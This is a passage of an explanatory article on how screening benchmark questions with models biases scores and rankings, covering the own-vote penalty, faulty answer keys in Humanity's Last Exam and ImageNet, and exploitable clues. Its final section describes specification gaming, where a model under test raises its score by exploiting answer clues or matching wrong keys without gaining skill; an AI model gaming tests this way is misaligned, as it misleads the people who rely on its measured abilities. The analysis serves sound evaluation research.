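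A baseline from a model that wasn't used in the screening avoids the retest gain, because no question was kept because that model happened to get it wrong. At the launch of Humanity's Last Exam, Phan and colleagues also tested Grok 2, which scored 3.0%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which scored 6.6%. Neither had been used to screen the questions, and both scored within the range of the four screening models listed above. This suggests that the scores were low largely because the questions were hard for all the models.

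To have such a baseline, a builder may need to keep a strong model out of the screening, which lets more easy questions through. That model should also come from a different model family, since a close relative of the screening model is likely to make similar mistakes. Readers can check this only if the builder names the screening models. *HumanSightBench* does not name them or give the threshold for removing a question, and it acknowledges that the effect on its rankings is therefore unknown.

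## How screening changes comparisons between models

Retest gain concerns one model and its own earlier answers, but most leaderboard readers want to compare different models. In those comparisons, a model used for screening starts at a disadvantage, the own-vote penalty. In the example of models M and N, this penalty alone could put N 40 points ahead of an equally accurate M. Screening with a panel spreads the penalty over several models but does not remove it.

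### Why a model's own vote can't help it

*Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) proves that a panel member can't raise its score by taking part in the screening. The proof compares two versions of a test. In one, the member votes on which questions to keep, and in the other an outside model votes in its place.

Suppose a benchmark builder uses models A, B, C and D to screen eight questions. The builder keeps a question if fewer than half of these models, so at most one, answer it correctly. Model E is not used in the screening. A and E each answer four of the eight questions correctly.

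| Question | Correct answers among B, C and D | A | E | Kept with A on the panel | Kept with E instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | right | wrong | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0 | wrong | right | yes | yes |
| 3 | 1 | wrong | right | yes | no |
| 4 | 1 | right | wrong | no | yes |
| 5 | 1 | wrong | wrong | yes | yes |
| 6 | 1 | right | right | no | no |
| 7 | 2 | right | wrong | no | no |
| 8 | 3 | wrong | right | no | no |

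Whatever the fourth model answers, a question stays if B, C and D all fail it and is removed if two or three of them succeed. The fourth model's result matters only when exactly one of B, C and D succeeds, as on questions 3 to 6. Among these, replacing A with E changes the outcome only for questions 3 and 4, where one of the two succeeds and the other fails. With A as the fourth model, question 3 stays because A fails it, and question 4 is removed because A answers it correctly.

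A and E are equally accurate on the pool, but whichever one is on the panel scores lower on the resulting test. With A on the panel, the test consists of questions 1, 2, 3 and 5, and A scores 25% to E's 50%. With E on the panel, it consists of questions 1, 2, 4 and 5, and E scores 25% to A's 50%.

The general case works the same way. Let s be the member's score on the test that results when the outsider votes. Putting the member back on the panel adds some number a of questions, all of which it fails, and removes some number b, all of which it answers correctly. If the resulting test has n questions, the member's score falls by

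[a·s + b·(1 − s)] / n.

The penalty can't be negative, because s lies between 0 and 1. In the example, a and b are both 1, s is 0.5 and n is 4, which gives the drop of 25 points. The result holds for any panel, threshold and pool of questions. If the member's vote never changes whether a question is kept, the penalty is zero. If the panel has only one member, the penalty is that model's whole score, which is why M scored zero.

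The proof holds only if the answers being scored are the same ones used for the screening. If the model is retested and gives new answers, the proof no longer guarantees a penalty. The size of the effect has to be measured in both cases, and on a retest, so does whether screening hurts or helps the model.

### How many points the vote costs

Li measured the penalty on stored answers to BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, and to MMLU. For each panel size, Li drew 100 random panels and applied the rules of BigCodeBench-Hard and MMLU-Pro. Li then replaced one panel member with an outside model and compared the removed member's score with its score when the same outside model replaced a different member. This separates the effect of the model's own vote from the effect of changing the panel.

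On BigCodeBench, a model lost 4.07 points when it was one of 8 panel members and 0.39 points when it was one of 96. Doubling the panel roughly halved the penalty. The penalty shrank more slowly on MMLU, from 6.48 points with 8 members to 1.03 with 64. Making the panel eight times larger, from 4 members to 32, cut it less than fivefold, from about 9.8 points to 2.1. Builders rarely use panels near that large. The figures don't carry over directly to Humanity's Last Exam, which used a stricter rule, but they suggest a penalty of several points is realistic for a small panel.

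Part of the penalty remains when the model answers differently worded prompts. BigCodeBench poses each task in two formats, one with detailed documentation and one with a shorter instruction. When panels of eight models screened tasks by voting with their detailed-format answers, members lost 4.05 points on those answers and 1.24 points on their short-format answers. Between 31% and 34% of the penalty carried over for panels of 4 to 64 models, whichever format was used for screening. That third probably reflects lasting weaknesses, since it appears under both wordings. The rest depends on the particular answers or format. If the models answered again in the screening format, their loss would probably fall between the loss on the screening answers and the loss in the other format.

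Related models also tend to share their lasting weaknesses. To test whether a model scores lower when related models vote on which questions to include, Li built panels of eight models, four of them from one model line. Li compared these with panels that kept only one of the four and replaced the other three with similarly accurate models from other lines. The line's remaining models, which never voted, scored 0.66 points lower on the questions chosen by the panels with four related models, relative to similar models from unaffected lines. Li detected the loss in six of the seven lines, ranging from 0.33 to just under 1 point.

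These losses are small, but a larger panel does not reliably remove them. When Li replaced a panel member together with its relatives on the panel, the extra loss due to the relatives stayed between 0.09 and 0.25 points on BigCodeBench and between 0.25 and 1.26 points on MMLU as panels grew, because larger random panels contained more relatives. Li inferred model lines from model names, so some groupings may be wrong.

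The eight models used to screen questions for MMLU-Pro show how unevenly screening can affect scores. Four of them were Llama-2 models. Stored MMLU answers exist for five of the eight, and Li compared their scores on the questions that MMLU-Pro kept with those of equally accurate models not used in the screening. On average, the five scored 1.68 points lower than expected. Llama-2-13b scored 5.36 points lower and Llama-2-7b 2.02 points lower, but Yi-6B scored 1.06 points higher. A gain is possible because the stored answers were not the ones used in the screening.

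Six of the panel's models had a similar average loss, 1.57 points, on MMLU-Pro's own questions, which have up to ten options instead of four. But about one in seven random groups of comparable models had a loss at least that large, so the result could reflect ordinary differences between models.

### Eighteen screening models

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen and colleagues tested how much a ranking of models depends on the choice of screening model. They used 18 models of the BERT generation, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. They ran AFLite, in the version that filters a separate evaluation set, with each model's representations in turn, then evaluated all 18 models on every filtered set.

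They did this on MNLI, SNLI and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. The tested copies were trained separately from the screening copies, and the results are averages over several training runs. The scored answers were not used in the filtering, so any penalty for a screening model had to come from the base model that the copies shared.

Stronger screening models produced harder tests for nearly every model. On the full MNLI evaluation set, most models scored between 80% and 90%. After the set was filtered with the strongest screening model, a large version of DeBERTa, none scored above 45%, on a task where guessing gives 33%. Results on SNLI were similar. On the two common-sense datasets, most models stayed far above chance, perhaps because those questions were already harder for them, which left fewer easy ones to filter out.

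The rankings changed depending on which model was used for screening. On MNLI and SNLI, screening with strong models greatly distorted the rankings from the full set. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, better models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order varied. The rankings were still unstable when Phang and colleagues excluded cases where a model was tested on questions screened by its own base model.

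In those cases, no model rose in rank when its own base model did the screening, and all but the weakest, which had no room to fall, dropped several places. This agrees with Li's later finding that part of the penalty applies to answers that had no role in the screening. Rank is a coarse measure, however, because when 18 models score within a narrow range, a model that loses a point or two can fall several places.

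Phang and colleagues also tested models on the three rounds of Adversarial NLI, whose questions people had written to fool a model. They trained the models only on SNLI and MNLI. In round 1, which was screened with BERT-Large, about half the models scored at chance and the stronger ones scored well above it. In rounds 2 and 3, which were screened with RoBERTa-Large, most models scored at chance, the largest DeBERTa models did better, and RoBERTa-Large itself scored well below chance.

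If the questions were simply too hard for a model, it would still get about a third of them right by guessing, so a score clearly below that suggests that screening selected questions the model gets wrong. The tested copy of RoBERTa was still at a disadvantage even though the screening copies had been trained on additional datasets that it had not. But only two of the 18 models, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large, had been used for screening in this kind of collection, and Phang and colleagues do not draw a firm conclusion from two cases. They recommend testing a wide range of models and not judging a dataset's difficulty by the scores of the models that screened it.

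### How low scores scramble a ranking

Phang and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for much of the reshuffling of model rankings. The harder the remaining questions are, the more often every model has to guess, and lucky guesses don't show which model is better.

Suppose two models average 84% and 80% on tests of 1,000 four-option questions, and their errors are independent. The standard error of the gap is then about 1.7 points, and the weaker model scores higher about 1% of the time. Now suppose a filter produces a test of the same length on which the same two models would average 27% and 26%. The gap shrinks to 1 point, its standard error grows to about 2 points, and the weaker model scores higher about 31% of the time.

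In the extreme case, every model guesses on every question and the ranking is random. Eighteen models form 153 pairs, and about half of those pairs would change order, whichever model did the screening. A change in ranking after filtering is therefore weak evidence of unfairness unless the models still score well above chance. Filtering also usually leaves fewer questions, which makes the scores noisier.

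Compression towards chance level may not fully explain the MNLI results. Phang and colleagues report filtered scores between about 35% and 45%. The original scores ranged from 79% to 91%, excluding the weakest model's 60%, so their spread was not much wider.

Phang and colleagues also found that, on three of the four datasets, the weakest models scored slightly better on tests screened by stronger models than on tests screened by weaker ones. This too suggests that different screening models left different kinds of question. They suggest that weak models rely on simple rules of thumb. If so, screening with a weak model would keep many questions on which those rules give the wrong answer. A strong model would answer those questions correctly, so screening with it would remove them.

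### Which pairs of models change places

To measure how much screening reorders models on a real benchmark, Li identified 6,580 of MMLU's 14,042 questions in MMLU-Pro. Li then compared 75 models, including the five panel members with stored answers and 70 models not derived from any panel member. For each of the 2,775 pairs of models, Li checked whether the one that did better on all the MMLU questions also did better on the 6,580 kept in MMLU-Pro.

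The order changed in 261 pairs. Random subsets of the same size, with the same number of questions from each subject, would usually change between 16 and 39. This count overstates the distortion, because nearly all the changes involved a model close to guessing. Of the 70 models outside the panel, 31 had scored below 40% on the full set. Those 31 scored between 24% and 27% on the kept questions, where guessing gives 25%. Among the 35 models that scored at least 30% on the kept questions, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, and random subsets would change between 1 and 8.

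Li chose the 30% cut-off after seeing the results, so it deserves some caution. Li also compared the kept questions with subsets matched on subject, estimated difficulty and the position of the correct answer. Position matters because a model that guesses one letter too often scores higher or lower depending on how often that letter is correct.

| Pairs of models compared | Pairs | Changed order | Expected from random subsets | Expected from matched subsets |
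|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel members and models not derived from them | 2,775 | 261 | 16–39 | not computed |
| The same, both scoring at least 30% | 595 | 7 | 1–8 | not computed |
| Only models outside the panel and not derived from it | 1,191 | 113 | 6–19 | 46–63 |
| The same, both scoring at least 30% | 241 | 3 | 0–4 | 1–5 |
| A Llama-2-7b descendant and a model not derived from the panel | 770 | 315 | 1–9 | 34–44 |

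Matching accounts for much, but not all, of the reordering among models outside the panel. The matched subsets were still up to about two points easier than the kept questions, which might explain some of the rest. Above the 30% cut-off, the count is again what chance would produce.

The descendants of Llama-2-7b, however, changed places with other models in 41% of pairs, about seven times as often as on the most demanding matched comparison. When Li added all 79 models derived from panel members to the original 75, the reversal in 36 pairs was too large to attribute to the choice of questions. In all 36, the model that fell behind descended from Llama-2-7b or Llama-2-13b.

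This fits the idea that a line with half the votes is disadvantaged by them, but does not prove it. MMLU-Pro's builders also reviewed the questions after the models had voted, and the published data do not show which step removed a given question. BigCodeBench-Hard, which keeps 148 of the 1,140 tasks, showed no sign of unusual reordering. Of 11,628 model pairs, 935 changed order, compared with between 615 and 975 for random subsets of 148 tasks.

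In these two benchmarks, the ranking therefore appears fairly reliable for models that score well above chance and have no relatives on the panel. Comparisons involving a panel member or one of its relatives are less reliable. Li recommends that builders name the panel's models and their lines, state how the rule handles ties, and keep each model's answer to each question. A leaderboard should also list panel members, and other models from their lines, separately from the rest.

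### The dispute over adversarial collection

Researchers had argued about this problem before these measurements existed. In 2021, Bowman and Dahl objected that a model can top such a test by making different errors from the model used to build it. They also worried that adversarial filtering tends to make a test less diverse because it is "mode-seeking", meaning that it concentrates on the kinds of question that defeat one model.

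They proposed repairing ordinary test sets instead, with broader coverage, more careful labels and enough questions to detect small differences. They did see a use for occasional adversarial competitions alongside a conventional benchmark. In these competitions, people try to fool each of several systems, and the organisers compare how hard it is to find valid failures. This avoids the handicap described above, because people search for each system's own errors instead of testing it on questions made from a rival's.

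Kiela and colleagues, who built the Dynabench platform, answered much the same objections in the same year, without naming Bowman and Dahl. They defend adversarial collection by arguing that worst-case performance matters more than average performance if people are going to rely on a model in critical systems. They accept that the questions may depend too heavily on the model used to collect them, and they propose using several models with different architectures, each trained from several random starting points. They had begun a fourth round of inference questions with two architectures.

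They also advise developers not to treat the newest round as the only test, but to report results on all rounds and on any good fixed test set, perhaps giving older rounds less weight. They concede the point about models that do not exist yet, calling it "a very valid criticism". They say a varied group of strong models is a reasonable stand-in for future ones, but not a guaranteed one.

In a footnote, Kiela and colleagues add that results on Adversarial NLI did not differ dramatically across models, so the dependence was "not necessarily a big problem yet". Phang and colleagues reported later that year that RoBERTa-Large scored below chance, which counts against this. Kiela and colleagues also cite rounds 2 and 3 as proof that using groups of models is workable, but the models in those groups all had the same architecture, so this could do little to reduce the benchmark's focus on weaknesses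 that RoBERTa models share.

The evidence on panels partly supports the proposed remedy. A larger panel reduces the penalty a model incurs from its own vote, and a more varied panel reduces the damage to related models. Neither restores the questions that screening removed. The advice to add a fixed, unscreened test set is more useful for that problem, because such a set would show whether a model that does well on another model's failures can also answer the questions the other model got right.

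The argument from worst cases has another weakness when the goal is to compare models. The questions that M gets wrong show something close to M's worst case, but they may be ordinary for N, whose worst failures could be on questions that M answered correctly. Adversarial collection is therefore easier to defend as a way to find a particular model's faults than as a way to rank it against others.

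Later work partly answers the worry about diversity. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) collected inference questions over 20 rounds, with and without a model for the writers to fool. Three of the four authors had also worked on Dynabench. The questions written against a model were more varied in vocabulary and grammar and had fewer giveaways. But this gain in variety came from questions about just ten passages, and the study tested the questions' value for training, not whether they rank models fairly. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) proved that, in an idealised mathematical setting, models may stop improving after three such rounds.

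### A benchmark that checked itself

Liu, Zirui Li and colleagues (2026) checked whether their benchmark, *JMedEthicBench*, favoured the models used to screen it. JMedEthicBench tests whether models refuse unethical medical requests in Japanese when a user builds up to them over a conversation. Two other models rate each reply from 1 to 10, with 10 the safest.

The builders put each of 3,350 harmful requests to five models, from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families, and kept the 1,935 that at least two models refused. Refusing is the correct behaviour here, so this screen selects for the models' successes, unlike the others in this section, which select for failures. The screening models and their relatives may therefore score too high. Li's algebra applies in reverse, because a model's own vote could only help it if the same answers counted towards the score. But the benchmark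 scores replies in longer conversations built from those requests, so the direction of any bias is unknown.

Liu and colleagues compared 15 models from the five screening families with three models from other families (Grok-4, GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2). The 15 averaged about 7.3 and the other three 6.2. A rank test on the 18 models gave a p-value of 0.30, so a difference this large would often arise by chance.

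With only three outsiders, such a test would miss a moderate bias. It compares each outsider with each of the 15 family models, and the family models would have had to win at least 40 of those 45 comparisons to reach the usual 5% threshold. The estimated range for the difference between the two groups ran from 0.03 to 2.11 points on a ten-point scale, so the data are compatible with almost no difference and with a difference of two points.

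Even a clear difference would not have shown that screening caused it, because models also differ in how safe they are. Claude and GPT models scored highest, averaging about 8.8, and Liu and colleagues note that these families are known for strong safety training. The eight models from the other three screening families averaged 5.96, slightly below the models from families not used in screening. A large advantage for every screening family is therefore unlikely, but a small one remains possible.

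Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model Liu and colleagues evaluated that had also done the screening. It scored 9.06, below Claude Opus 4.1 at 9.36, and they take this as evidence against a bias. But Opus 4.1 may be the safer model, in which case Sonnet 4 could have gained several tenths of a point from the screening and still scored lower.

Models from some of the same families had also generated the conversations, and Liu and colleagues tested whether this affected scores. For each of three families, they compared its models' scores on 300 conversations the family had generated with their scores on 300 from others, adjusting for each model's average score and each conversation's difficulty. Claude models scored 1.11 points lower on conversations generated by Claude, while Gemini and Qwen models showed no clear difference. Because this test compares each family with itself, it can detect much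 smaller effects than the previous check, but it doesn't measure the effect of who screened the requests.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that three outside models give the comparison little power and the screening and evaluated models share much of their training history. A direct check would use the screening votes. Under a rule of at least two refusals, a model's vote decides whether a request is included only when exactly one of the other four models refused it. If the builders still have the five models' replies, they could count those requests, remove the ones that Claude Sonnet 4's refusal kept in the benchmark, and see how far Claude Sonnet 4's score falls compared with the scores of Grok-4, GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2.

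## Why faulty questions pile up in screened benchmarks

A model can also fail a question because the question is faulty. In one problem from SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, Allan brings five balloons to the park, and Jake brings six and then buys three more. The question is how many balloons Jake brought. The right answer is six, but the answer key gives nine. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) lists this among errors from fifteen benchmarks.

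Screening with a model that reads carefully can keep a faulty question that screening with a weaker model would remove. On the balloon problem, the careful model's answer doesn't match the key, so the screen keeps the question. If a weaker model just adds the last two numbers, it gets nine, which matches the key, and the screen removes the question.

### How a small error rate grows

Suppose a pool has 1,000 questions, of which 20 (2%) have a wrong answer key. The screening model answers 90% of the sound questions correctly and never matches a wrong key. It fails 98 of the 980 sound questions and is marked wrong on all 20 faulty ones. The builder keeps these 118 questions, about 17% of which are faulty.

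Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once its effect is known, covers the general case. If e is the share of faulty questions in the pool and a is the model's accuracy on sound questions, the share of faulty questions among the failures is

e / [e + (1 − e)(1 − a)].

| Screening model's accuracy on sound questions | Sound questions kept | Faulty questions kept | Share faulty | Score of a perfect model |
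|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 490 | 20 | 4% | 96% |
| 90% | 98 | 20 | 17% | 83% |
| 99% | about 10 | 20 | 67% | 33% |

Screening removes sound questions but keeps all 20 faulty ones, so the faulty share rises. The remedies for retest gain and the own-vote penalty have the same effect, since they require several failures in a row or failures by several models.

Human checking helps less when the screening model is more accurate. If reviewers catch 16 of the 20 faulty questions and reject no sound ones, 4 faulty questions remain. These make up 4% of the test if the screening model was 90% accurate, but 29% (4 of about 14) if it was 99% accurate. Nie and colleagues' checkers rejected a larger share of the apparent failures once Adversarial NLI used stronger screening models, although the source passages and the number of tries also changed.

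The last column of the table shows why it can be hard to judge whether a benchmark is saturated. If the best models all score about 83% on the 118 questions, the test may already be saturated, but a reader who doesn't know how many answer keys are wrong could easily mistake that score for a temporary plateau that a better model will break.

### Counting wrong labels after a screen

In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) measured this build-up on ImageNet, where a model has to name the object in a picture. Two research groups have had people recheck the labels of all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, so Guo could apply any screen to these images and count the wrong labels among those that remained.

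According to the more recent of the two checks, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. The share was 28% among the images that one classifier, ResNet-50, got wrong, and 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in the main group got wrong (69% by the older check). Each time a stricter screen halved the number of remaining images, the share of wrong labels grew by a factor of about 1.4.

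Only 11% of the images that all 66 classifiers misclassified were the kind a benchmark builder wants, with a correct label, a single object, and no classifier's answer matching anything in the picture. Many of the others had a correct label but showed several objects. Guo also ranked the images by the classifiers' confidence in the original label, lowest first, which is a common way to search for label errors. Among the same number of images from the top of that ranking, 58% had wrong labels, so the screen found label errors about as well as a method designed to find them.

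These measurements show that models sometimes match a wrong answer key, which the simple calculation above assumes never happens. By Guo's counts, all 66 classifiers missed the given label on only about a fifth of the wrongly labelled images. Screening still raised the share of wrong labels steeply, because all 66 missed the label on fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled images. The classifiers may have matched many wrong labels because they were trained on ImageNet's labels and learned its labelling patterns.

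Careful selection by people can undo the effect. ImageNet-A consists of web images that ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong, from which people picked clear pictures of a single object. When Guo applied a similar screen to ImageNet images from the same 200 classes, without the human step, the share of wrong labels rose from 6.5% to 24.1%. One annotator checked 200 images from the released ImageNet-A, could not decide on 60, and judged 10% of the rest to be wrongly labeled. Depending on the undecided images, the true figure could be anywhere from 7% to 37%, but there is no clear sign that wrong labels built up.

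Human checking misses some faulty labels. The builders of ImageNet-Hard removed 2,280 images with debatable labels and estimated that about 15% of the remaining labels were wrong. Guo found that 32% of the benchmark's images from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers.

Other kinds of questions show a similar pattern. In *FinExam-10K* (2026), a benchmark of finance exam questions, 17 models all failed the same 188 questions, and 141 of these lacked part of the context they referred to. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, checked every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly against the original exams and found two wrong answer keys. The remaining questions were hard, needed an image, or referred to another question that the model had not seen.

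### When people disagree about the answer

A question can also lack a single right answer. Phang and colleagues examined this in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, the study that filtered four datasets with 18 different models. Two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, include five people's separate judgements on each question. The answer key uses the label that at least three of the five chose, and questions without such a majority were left out.

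The stronger the model used for filtering, the less these people had agreed on the questions that remained. Their agreement was high on the questions removed in the first pass, whichever model did the filtering. Stronger models did not consistently leave fewer questions, so the pattern wasn't simply a result of keeping a smaller set.

Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the remaining questions were hard enough for careless people to get wrong, ambiguous, or mislabelled. They cite earlier research showing that people can persistently disagree about such questions. For example, some readers of "a man is holding a guitar case" will conclude that he is a musician, while others will say that he may or may not be. Neither group has made a mistake, so a benchmark builder who deletes every such question removes a real feature of language from the test.

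This is a good reply to the charge that screening only collects errors, but the usual scoring is still unreliable. Suppose 60% of people would choose "entailment" for a question and 40% would choose "neutral". If the builder asks five people, the majority will choose "neutral" about 32% of the time, so the answer key depends heavily on who happened to answer. A test full of such questions ranks models partly by whether they happen to match one small group of annotators.

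Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more judgements on these questions and scoring models on how well they predict the whole spread of answers. On the 60/40 question, model A might be certain of "entailment", while B gives "entailment" a probability of 60% and "neutral" 40%, and C is certain of "neutral". If the key is "entailment", ordinary accuracy gives A and B full marks and C nothing. One way to score the spread is to measure how much of a model's probability would have to move to match the spread of judgements. By that measure, B has an error of zero, A of 0.4 and C of 0.6. B now scores better than A, and the gap between A and C is much smaller.

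The method needs many more annotators, since five votes give only a rough idea of the spread of answers. It also suits some questions better than others. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found benchmark questions with two identical options and others whose answer depends on an unstated convention. The spread of human answers to these questions mostly reflects poor wording, so it would be better to rewrite them. On a factual question, such as the mass of a molecule, most people can be wrong.

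### The audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Errors could build up in Humanity's Last Exam because it combined a strict screen with a review that did not verify every answer. In July 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published an audit of the exam's chemistry and biology questions. According to *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), FutureHouse checked the 321 text-only questions in these subjects with one of its agents and with independent experts. Published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation.

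FutureHouse then released a smaller, vetted set of questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Ríos attributes the errors to the rule that models had to fail the questions. The audit can't confirm this, because nobody knows how many of the submitted questions were faulty. But the number need not have been large. Only about 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts passed the screen, so if every faulty question passed, the screen would have multiplied their share by about 5.4, for example from 3% of attempts to 16% of the questions sent to reviewers.

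Phan and colleagues, who built the benchmark, revised their paper in response. They estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers across the whole public set. After the audit they arranged a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions, which found disagreement on about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count a question as disputed. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents the 18% as an error rate. Phan and colleagues call it disagreement, which is more accurate because the dissenting expert may be wrong. They also started HLE-Rolling, a version of the benchmark that can change as people report problems.

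In the most thorough check, *HLE-Verified* (February 2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues reviewed all 2,500 questions. They confirmed 668 without changes, revised 1,143, and could not settle whether the other 689 were valid.

In the first of two stages, outside experts judged the question, the answer and the reference solution separately. Several AI models also tried each question eight times, and a program compared their answers with the key. Staff experts then weighed both kinds of evidence and passed a question only if they found nothing wrong with its wording or answer. The second stage covered only mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science. Two teams of experts independently proposed repairs to the faulty questions, models suggested others, and staff experts chose among these proposals or combined them.

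One of the repaired questions was about a technique in which a small "draft" model proposes words and a larger "target" model accepts or rejects them. Test-takers had to give the expected acceptance rate when the same model plays both roles. The original answer was slightly below 1, because different hardware operations cause tiny numerical differences. The experts changed it to exactly 1, since the question was about the algorithm rather than the hardware.

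| Check | Questions covered | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse, July 2025 | 321 in chemistry and biology, text only | Answers that published research contradicts | About 29%, with a further 20% open to interpretation |
| Phan and colleagues | The whole public set, estimated | Answers that experts disagree with | 15.4% |
| Phan and colleagues, after the audit | Biology, chemistry and health | Answers that experts disagree with | About 18%, or 25% with one dissenter |
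| Zhai and colleagues, February 2026 | All 2,500 | Questions revised for any reason | 46% |
| | | Questions left uncertain | 28% |

The first reason for the wide range is that the reviews covered different subjects. Biology and chemistry seem to have more disputed answers than the benchmark as a whole, so FutureHouse's 29% is not comparable with the 15.4%. The 18% is a closer match, but that review also included health questions.

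The standard of proof matters as much. The step from 18% to 25% came entirely from counting a single dissenter. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) gives a more extreme case, in which three AI judges checked 450 suspicious human labels, each marking the better of two chatbot replies. One judge found 191 wrong labels, at least two agreed on 118, and all three agreed on only 38.

The 46% in the last check is not an error rate. Zhai and colleagues counted a question as revised even if they changed only the reference solution, which has no effect on scores. "Uncertain" often means they lacked the expertise to decide. They left undecided roughly two thirds to three quarters of the engineering and humanities answers that had not passed the first stage.

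In their test results, most models gained about 26% as much on the full set as on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. This suggests that about a quarter of the text-only questions had such a change. Some changes only repaired notation, so the share of questions with a wrong answer was probably lower.

### Hidden gains and rewarded mistakes

Zhai and colleagues report testing eight models on the original and corrected text-only questions and give the average gain as 7 to 10 points, but their results table lists seven models, with gains of 7.8 to 11.5 points. The gains quoted in their text differ from the table by up to 0.7 points. On questions whose wording or answer had been changed, the gains were 30 to 40 points.

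| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
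| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

After correction, every model did better on the changed questions than on the test as a whole, as one would expect if many of these questions had passed the screen because they were faulty rather than hard. But the experts used the models' own answers as part of their evidence, and a correction that moves the key towards the models' usual answers will raise scores whether or not it is right. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, but four of the other six models gained more than Qwen3-Max-Thinking, so there is no sign that the corrections favoured it.

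Checking with several models doesn't remove this risk, because models share mistakes. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026), researchers ran 16 model configurations three times each on a problem about effective gravity. Of the 48 runs, 27 returned the same wrong value. A majority vote would have made that value the answer in the key, which is one reason the researchers relied on the textbook's printed answer where there was one.

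Faulty questions hide progress in two ways. First, they shrink every gain. When 17% of a test is faulty, a model that improves by 10 points on the sound questions gains only about 8 points overall. Second, they make a model appear to have more errors left to fix than it does. In the example with 118 questions, a model that answers 93 of the 98 sound ones correctly scores 79% and appears to make 25 errors, but only five are real. A successor that makes no errors would score just 4 points higher.

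Models that match wrong answers in the key cause the opposite distortion. A model may make the same mistake as the person who wrote the question, or it may have seen the published answers in its training data. Since only 98 of the 118 questions are sound, a model that scores 90% must have matched at least eight wrong answers. The model with the highest score could therefore be less accurate than one that scores 83%.

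Guo found both effects in ImageNet-Hard by rescoring the pictures taken from ImageNet, accepting only objects that people had found in them. For the best of 103 models, 26% of the answers originally marked wrong were right, but 13% of those marked right named something that was not in the picture. These corrections nearly cancelled out, so the model's accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%. When Guo added the new labels but still accepted the old ones, the same model's score rose by 8 points.

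The stricter scoring changed the order of models only a little, moving those in the top ten by at most two places. The seven models in the table above also kept their order after correction, though the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 15.5 points to 11.8. The evidence so far suggests that faulty questions distort models' scores more than their ranking.

A benchmark builder who rechecks only the questions that models fail will find wrong answer keys that lower models' scores but miss wrong keys that match the models' answers. Correcting only the first kind tends to raise scores. Reviewers for *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, checked the 20 questions that the fewest models answered correctly and the 20 that all 21 models answered correctly. They withdrew 21 of these 40 questions from scoring, 2 for removal and 19 for revision.

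## Clues that later models can exploit

A model can score points by matching a wrong answer key. It can also answer a sound question correctly without doing the task, because screened benchmarks often contain clues to their own answers. This is specification gaming by the model under test, since its score rises without its skill improving. It can happen without anyone intending it, because training rewards right answers however the model reaches them.

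### Ruling out the screening model's answer

If a builder keeps only the questions that M answered wrongly, anyone who knows M's answers can rule them out and guess among the remaining options. On a question with k options, this raises the chance of guessing correctly from 1/k to 1/(k − 1).

| Options | Plain guessing | Guessing after crossing out M's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% |
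| 4 | 25% | 33% |
| 10 | 10% | 11% |

If a question has two options, the one M didn't choose is always right. Ruling out M's wrong answer helps very little when the question calls for a short written answer, as most in Humanity's Last Exam do, because countless other answers remain possible.

The trick works only if M's original answers are known or M still gives the same ones. Suppose M retakes the finished test and gets a share t of it right. Crossing out its new answers then removes some right options, and a guess among the other k − 1 options succeeds (1 − t)/(k − 1) of the time. This beats plain guessing only if M's retest score is below chance. In the earlier pool of 1,000 questions, here with four options each, M scored 35% on the retest after one screening attempt, so crossing out its new answers would lower the guesser's score from 25% to about 22%. After four screening attempts,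 M scored 5.6% on the retest, and the trick would raise the guesser's score to about 31%.

ARC's Challenge Set is close to the ideal case because its two screening programs are simple and still fail almost every question. Ruling out their answers would raise the accuracy of guessing to about 33% on questions where both chose the same wrong option, and to about 50% where they chose different ones. On WinoGrande, the option that most of AFLite's classifiers rejected is often wrong, because AFLite keeps some questions that most of them answered correctly. This makes WinoGrande harder to exploit than its two-option format would suggest.

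A strong model would also gain little from crossing out M's answers. If it can solve 80% of the questions on a four-option test and guesses the rest, it scores 85%, and crossing out M's answers would add less than two points.

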